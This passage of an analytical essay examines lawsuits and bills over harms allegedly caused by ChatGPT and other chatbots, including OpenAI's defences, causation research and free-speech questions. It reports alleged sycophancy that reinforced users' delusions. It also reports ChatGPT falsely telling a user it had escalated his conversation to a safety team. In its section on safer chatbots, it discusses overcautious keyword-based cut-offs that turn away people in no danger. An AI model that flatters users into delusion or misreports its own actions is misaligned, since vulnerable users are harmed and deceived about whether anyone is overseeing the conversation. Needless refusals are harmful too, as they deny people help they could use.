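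OpenAI supported the petition. The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, which is suing on behalf of the estate of Suzanne Adams. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions. Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition on 3 February 2026 and joined twelve cases under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, or JCCP 5431. The cases came from Los Angeles, San Francisco, Alameda and San Diego counties, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*.

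Murphy also paused the cases until a judge was assigned to run the proceeding. Until then, neither side could ask the court to rule on the complaints or on disputes over evidence. The pause may help explain the disagreement. OpenAI had already asked for one and stood to gain from answering the main legal questions once, while the Raines, who had the oldest case, now had to wait for the others.

Coordination does not merge the suits or require one trial for everyone, and it covers only cases in California state courts. Soelberg's estate has a separate federal suit. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reported that on 13 April 2026 federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss that suit solely on the basis of the state case over the death of Soelberg's mother.

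In June 2026, Bergman's firm joined Tech Justice Law (formerly the Tech Justice Law Project) and the trial firm Susman Godfrey in another wrongful-death suit, set out in Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026). Judge Ethan Schulman took charge of the coordinated proceeding and approved the plaintiffs' leadership in August. By 1 December the proceeding had grown to 33 suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), and whether ChatGPT is a product remained a central question. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, published the same day, described the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

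### OpenAI's defences

OpenAI argues that product liability law does not apply to ChatGPT because it is a service. Bergman responds that the families are challenging "deliberate design decisions" that put emotional intimacy ahead of safety. Kuhl's and Conway's conflicting rulings on whether product liability law applies do not bind Schulman. If he agrees with OpenAI, the strict liability claims would fail, but ordinary negligence claims could survive, as they did against Meta and YouTube.

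In November 2025, OpenAI filed its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, setting out its defences of misuse and causation. It said that Adam had broken its terms, which required parental consent for users under 18 and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm or getting around its safeguards. It also said that he had suicidal thoughts before he started using ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in the very way OpenAI had programmed it to act.

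The misuse defence is weak if OpenAI could have foreseen the use, because California expects manufacturers to allow for foreseeable misuse. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of weekly users, about 1.2 million out of 800 million, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It published the figure after the deaths, but a company with so many users could hardly have been surprised that some were in crisis.

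The same figure does little to prove that ChatGPT made people worse, because some of those counted may already have been suicidal when they turned to it. The plaintiffs need only show that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in each injury, not the sole cause, but they will still need medical evidence about each person. Brooks acknowledges in his complaint that "AI psychosis" is not a clinical term and that researchers have yet to determine how common the problem is. He also says the harm is greatest among people already at risk, which OpenAI could use to argue that something else caused the injury. That argument may be weaker against Brooks, who says he had no earlier mental illness, than against a plaintiff with a long medical history.

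In a Florida suit over a mass shooting, which is not part of the California proceeding, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument fits the California cases less well, because the injured person was usually the user and the plaintiffs say the danger was visible in the conversations. Still, a message stored on OpenAI's servers does not prove that anyone at the company read it. Brooks alleges that ChatGPT falsely claimed to have reported his conversation to OpenAI's safety team. His later email did reach a human support agent, who acknowledged a "critical failure" in the safeguards, but by then he had recovered from the delusion.

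OpenAI has also invoked the First Amendment in litigation over the same shooting. A victim's widow argues that free speech does not protect the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Bergman's firm expected the same defence in California.

OpenAI's terms of use could also keep an adult's case from reaching a jury. According to Brooks, they require arbitration and limit the company's total liability to $100 or the amount the user paid, whichever is greater. He argues that the terms are too unfair to enforce. He says the sign-up page has a large black "Continue" button below a faint line stating that clicking it means accepting the terms, and that users can proceed without opening them.

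### Changes to ChatGPT and the Habib suit

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged the problem with long conversations in a blog post, "Helping people when they need it most". In September 2025 it introduced parental controls, which let parents with linked accounts turn off memory and set hours when a teenager cannot use ChatGPT. The next month it said it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve the model's responses, and that this had cut unsatisfactory ones by 65 to 80 per cent by its own measure. In February 2026 it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

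These changes address several of the alleged defects, but whether a jury may treat them as evidence depends on the type of claim. California generally bars plaintiffs from using later safety improvements to prove negligence, to avoid discouraging companies from making them. The state's Supreme Court has held that this rule does not apply to strict liability claims. The decision on whether ChatGPT is a product could therefore affect which evidence jurors see as well as what the families have to prove.

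The changes also came before the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, in April 2026. Bergman's firm and Tech Justice Law sued for his family in October, the same month that eight state attorneys general brought their own suits against OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Tech Justice Law (2026) alleges that ChatGPT led Mathias, without prompting, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. His family also alleges that when he expressed suicidal thoughts in late March, ChatGPT did not end the conversation or alert emergency services.

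Lawyers for Mathias's family expect the case to join the coordinated proceeding, which began with claims about GPT-4o. But his father says the conversations that changed him took place over three months, and OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT more than two months before Mathias died. If most of those conversations involved a later model, evidence about GPT-4o's rushed launch would not be enough, and the family would need to show that the later model was also defective, despite OpenAI's changes.

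## Bergman's public case for chatbot liability, and the objections

Bergman argues that technology companies will make their products safer only when injuries cost them money. He made this case on 18 March 2026 at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on Section 230, and Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2026) records it in his own words. He was mostly talking about social media, but he told the senators that his firm's chatbot cases also concern "basically a design flaw". His argument has four steps:

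1. Companies choose designs that will foreseeably hurt some users.
2. The companies do not bear the cost of those injuries. Families bear it, along with doctors, police, clergy and insurers.
3. Civil liability would make the companies bear it.
4. Companies that had to bear the cost would choose safer designs.

Bergman said that angry senators and bad press had not changed the companies' behaviour, so only a financial cost would. He attributes this reasoning to the economist Milton Friedman and to Richard Posner, a judge who applied economics to law. He wants technology companies to owe the same duty of reasonable care as other businesses, but he does not want Congress to repeal Section 230.

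His colleague Laura Marquez-Garrett goes further and argues from blame. She said that a person who sent the messages Zane Shamblin received would face a manslaughter investigation. Bergman's economic argument doesn't depend on blame, because a company can respond to the cost of an injury whether or not anyone there deserves punishment.

### The deterrence step in numbers

Every figure in this example is invented. A chatbot company is considering a safeguard that would cost it $20 million a year, including lost subscriptions. The safeguard would prevent six serious injuries a year, each causing $5 million of harm. The safeguard is worth having because it would prevent $30 million of harm a year, but whether it saves the company money depends on how often the company has to pay for the injuries.

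| What the company pays for injuries | Damages the safeguard saves it | Result after the $20 million cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $20 million loss |
| Full damages in one case out of three | $10 million | $10 million loss |
| Full damages in every case | $30 million | $10 million gain |
| Triple damages in one case out of three | $30 million | $10 million gain |

With ordinary damages, the company gains from the safeguard only if it expects to pay for more than two-thirds of the harm. Many families never learn that a chatbot was involved, decide not to sue, or cannot prove their case. Bergman's argument therefore holds only if the rate of successful claims is high or the damages in each case are well above the harm.

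### What companies could foresee

Bergman's best evidence that companies knowingly choose harmful designs comes from the Los Angeles trial. He told the Senate that internal documents showed employees raising alarms and executives rejecting any change that would reduce profit or engagement. But those documents concern social media, and Garcia settled before a trial could produce similar evidence about Character.AI.

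Bergman believes chatbot companies have a different motive from social media companies. In an April 2026 interview with Hepburn (*California Jury Finds Meta and Google Liable in Social Media Addiction Case*), he said social media runs on an "attention economy" and chatbots on an "intimacy economy". In his account, people who form an emotional bond with a chatbot reveal more about what influences their purchases, which gives the company more ways to manipulate them.

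This explanation fits some chatbots better than others. A subscriber who pays a flat fee and talks to ChatGPT for 14 hours a day, as Allan Brooks says he did, adds to OpenAI's computing costs without paying any more. Attachment could still be profitable if it stops people cancelling. But a negligence claim doesn't require such a motive. OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on users' approval, and a company can foresee that such training will encourage flattery even if it doesn't want anyone to become dependent.

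Bergman also says that researchers at Google warned about human-like chatbots in 2020 and lost their jobs. An early warning helps show the danger was foreseeable, but the plaintiffs would still have to connect it to a particular design.

Spier and Van Loo (2025) reject the assumption that customers will abandon dangerous online platforms without court intervention, partly because platforms can profit from tolerating bad actors. Customers are even less likely to abandon a chatbot that flatters them, because they tend to enjoy the flattery and may not recognise the danger.

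### Research on causation

Bergman's firm, the Social Media Victims Law Center, tells potential clients in *ChatGPT Lawsuits for Suicide & Self Harm (2026)* that using ChatGPT before an injury is not enough for a claim. A plaintiff has to show that chatbots can cause this kind of injury and that one did so in this case. Asbestos lawyers had an advantage because mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, has few known causes besides asbestos, while suicide and delusions have many causes.

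In 2025 researchers from MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week trial that randomly assigned 981 people to text or voice chatbots and to different kinds of conversation. People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the participants decided how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The trial did not measure suicide or delusions, and both are too rare for researchers to learn much about them from a trial of that size.

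Other research found benefits. Miers and Yeh, in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, cite a study of more than 1,000 users of the companion chatbot Replika, 30 of whom said it had helped them avoid suicide. In another study they cite, 13 per cent of people aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots for mental health advice, and more than 92 per cent of those users said the advice was helpful.

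These answers are weak evidence of safety. People who died could not take part, and a person whose chatbot is reinforcing a delusion may well call it helpful, as Brooks might have halfway through his three weeks.

The evidence of harm has the opposite bias. Meetali Jain, whose organisation is co-counsel in most of the firm's chatbot cases, estimates that about 250 people have contacted it about chatbot harms since May 2024. In The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘Social media on steroids’* (2026), she said that roughly 80 per cent were men and that some had used chatbots for 10 to 16 hours a day at their worst. Because these people came forward after something had gone wrong, the figures can't show how often chatbots harm their users or whether men are at greater risk.

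An individual plaintiff may have better evidence than the researchers do. Asbestos victims often had to reconstruct their exposure from decades earlier, whereas chat logs record every message with its date. The logs can show whether the user or the chatbot first raised an idea and how the user's thinking changed afterwards, but not what would have happened without the chatbot.

The gap in the research also affects the deterrence argument. Without a real number to replace the invented "six serious injuries", nobody can yet calculate how much a given safeguard is worth.

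### Sycophancy, design and content

Bergman's social media cases depend on separating a platform's design from its content. He told the Senate that an addictive feed could show children "moon beams and rainbows" and still harm them. Sycophancy can't be separated from content in this way, because a chatbot flatters people only through what it writes. If ChatGPT had told Brooks that his theory was nonsense, the alleged defect would have disappeared.

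This causes little trouble under Section 230. Even Daphne Keller, a Stanford scholar who defended the law at the hearing, appeared to agree with other witnesses that it doesn't cover an AI company's own output. For chatbots, the line between design and content matters mainly because of the First Amendment.

The families can argue that the defect lies in the training. Before the model wrote any of the replies in question, OpenAI had decided to reward replies that users liked, and that decision affected conversations on every subject. When OpenAI withdrew the update it called "overly supportive but disingenuous" (Lawdragon, 2026), it replaced the model and did not have to edit individual answers, which is good evidence of a design choice. But a court that ordered OpenAI to train a less agreeable model would still be changing what ChatGPT tells people, so the free-speech question remains.

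### Chatbot output and free speech

Bergman told the senators that his firm had overcome a First Amendment challenge in *Garcia*. The firm had overcome it only at the first stage, because Judge Conway left open whether the app's output was speech.

Becca Branum works at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group that supported a brief in that case. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025), she warned that if courts rule that chatbot output is not protected speech, the government could restrict chatbots according to viewpoint, for example by allowing them to recognise only two genders. She added that users have a right to receive information.

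Bergman replied that chatbot output doesn't communicate any person's thoughts. He called it "purely a process of statistical correlation" and said that once a company has set some rough parameters, the chatbot is "on its own".

This is one of the weaker parts of his case. It doesn't answer Branum's point about users, because a ban on chatbots discussing abortion would keep information from them even if no human had written it. It also fits awkwardly with Bergman's claim that companies deliberately design chatbots to form emotional bonds. The two claims are compatible, since a company can design a machine without choosing each of its sentences. But the more evidence his firm finds that OpenAI carefully shaped ChatGPT's personality, the more easily OpenAI can call the result its own expression.

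Bergman's better answer is that the law does not protect all speech. He gave the Senate the examples of libel and online grooming. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, made a similar argument to Bloomberg Government and noted that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide. Under this approach, a family could sue over particular conversations without giving the government control over everything a chatbot writes, which would address much of Branum's concern.

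A defamation suit against Google follows the same approach. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July Google failed to end the case, which concerns false statements by its AI. A defamation claim treats the AI's words as statements, so the question is whether the law protects them.

The law professor Eugene Volokh objects that great literature is often emotionally manipulative too. He told Bloomberg Government that a jury should not decide whether *Romeo and Juliet* portrays suicide too favourably, or punish a work for what a tiny fraction of its audience does. But a chatbot, unlike a play, can respond to someone who has just described his plans for suicide. The objection is stronger in the delusion cases. Telling an adult that his mathematics is brilliant is not libel, grooming or encouragement of suicide, so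 Brooks would need another argument that the First Amendment doesn't protect it.

Bergman praised the Supreme Court's analysis in *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), which may support giving chatbot conversations less First Amendment protection. The father of a dead Marine lost that case because the people picketing his son's funeral were addressing public issues. But the court also said that speech on purely private matters often receives less protection, and a conversation between one user and a chatbot is usually private.

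### Whether companies would pay

Injury suits leave out many people whom a chatbot may harm. *To Fix Social Media, Make Companies Pay the Price of Compulsive Use* (2026), an article published by Harvard Law School, points out that courts recognise purely mental injuries only in extreme cases. It concludes that suits against social media companies will never significantly change the companies' behaviour. A person who loses sleep and friends to a chatbot, but has no diagnosis, would probably have no claim either. The article's conclusion may be too pessimistic, because a company that makes its chatbot less flattering to prevent a few deaths also protects users with milder problems.

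Senator John Curtis remarked to Bergman that, as a lawyer, Bergman would love a system that produced lots of lawsuits. Bergman answered that courts can adapt the law over time, whereas Congress sets it at one moment. That is a fair defence of courts, but it doesn't address his financial interest. Contingency fees let families without money sue, but they also encourage firms to choose cases with severe injuries and clear evidence, and to settle when a trial might have established more.

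The confidential settlements in the Character.AI cases weaken deterrence in another way, because competitors can't see how much the companies paid. The settlements also avoided trials that might have made internal documents public.

A company can't pay more than it has, either. Character Technologies' bankruptcy sale would raise about $45 million at most for all its creditors, so the threat of a larger judgment would add little deterrence. Keller argued that large companies can survive legal costs that destroy small ones, citing Veoh, a YouTube rival that won its copyright case but went bankrupt in the process. Bergman believes companies of every size should take reasonable care. That is a sensible safety rule, but it could leave users with fewer chatbots to choose from.

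### Whether chatbots would become safer

Bergman credits Character.AI with significant progress and told Hepburn that "it took a lawsuit to get them there". But the company also faced other pressure before it banned open-ended chat for minors. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into chatbots and children in September 2025, and California's governor signed a law regulating chatbots in mid-October. Tech Justice Law Project's *Ensuring AI Safety* lists state investigations alongside the lawsuits, even though the organisation had an interest in claiming the credit.

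Liability could also make chatbots too cautious. Miers and Yeh, a law professor and a law student at the University of Akron, expect companies that fear liability to recommend a crisis line at any sign of distress or to end the conversation. They say this can deepen a person's shame and discourage them from saying more. Bergman favours cutting off the conversation, which he compared to an app locking people out after several wrong passwords. He said of companies that struggle to recognise a crisis, "if you can't get it right, don't do it at all."

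His own economic reasoning weakens his case here. A company may have to pay if a conversation ends in a death, but nobody sues when a chatbot refuses a conversation that would have helped, so the loss falls on the user. In Hepburn's informal tests, Character.AI stopped conversations based on keywords, and chatbots had trouble telling frustration from suicidal thoughts, which suggests that this loss could be real. A keyword system will cut off some people who are in no danger and miss some who are in danger.

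Excessive liability has driven useful products off the market before. In the 1980s lawsuits led several vaccine makers to leave the US market, and in 1986 Congress limited the suits and created a compensation fund. Miers and Yeh suggest that lawmakers consider a shield like Section 230 for chatbots, but Section 230 has no fund for injured people.

The objection is much weaker against other safeguards. A chatbot can keep talking to someone in distress without agreeing that life isn't worth living. Spier and Van Loo argue that platform liability need not have a chilling effect, partly because automated monitoring is now feasible. Miers and Yeh cite UCLA research in which language models detected signs of distress that existing methods often miss. They offer it as a reason for optimism about chatbots, but it would also help a plaintiff who has to prove that a safer design was possible.

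### The states' consumer-protection suits

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed coordinated suits in their own courts. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful. They also say the company used sycophancy and imitated human emotion to make users dependent, and collected children's data without proper consent.

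Stanciuc (2026), in *'OpenAI is hurting kids'*, reports that the states also allege a public nuisance. They seek changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties, damages and limits on developing AI models that can improve themselves. OpenAI responded that no system is perfect and that ChatGPT has protections for different ages that many other AI products lack.

A consumer-protection suit avoids several difficulties the families face. A state can usually prove deception by comparing what a company told the public with what it knew, without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death. The First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial claims, and OpenAI's terms of use don't bind a state that never agreed to them. Alaap Shah, a lawyer quoted in ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*, said existing consumer laws might reach AI tools that mislead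 or emotionally exploit people. The nuisance claims will be harder to prove, because the states must link ChatGPT to a danger to public health.

States can also demand far more money. Meta's $17 billion settlement with 47 states was about 4,000 times what the Los Angeles jury ordered it to pay K.G.M. The settlement covers millions of users and the verdict only one, but the larger sum will matter more to a company deciding whether to redesign a product. However, a state's penalties need not go to the people who were hurt, while private suits can compensate them. Garcia's suit also reached court almost two years before the eight states acted.

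### Liability bills

In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act. It would apply product liability law to AI systems and let people sue developers over harm the systems cause. According to AI Standard of Care, a website on AI liability, Bergman's firm supports the bill, and the bill would let states keep stronger protections.

The act would give the families much of what they are asking for in the California proceeding, where OpenAI denies that ChatGPT is a product. It would not settle the free-speech dispute, because Congress can't override the First Amendment, and the families would still have to prove causation.

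California's Assembly Bill 2, which concerns social media, addresses injuries that never lead to a payment. Fair Observer explains that a platform that carelessly injured a child would owe three times the child's actual damages or $5,000 per violation up to $1 million, whichever is larger. In the invented example, tripling the damages was enough to make the safeguard worthwhile even though only one case in three succeeded. Tripling damages would also increase the pressure on companies to be overcautious.

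Bergman wants legislation as well as lawsuits. He told the Senate that more children would die if Congress waited for the courts, and he supports the GUARD Act, a bipartisan bill that would restrict chatbots directly. In 2026, Fair Observer was still urging lawmakers to pass the AI LEAD Act. Bills that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.
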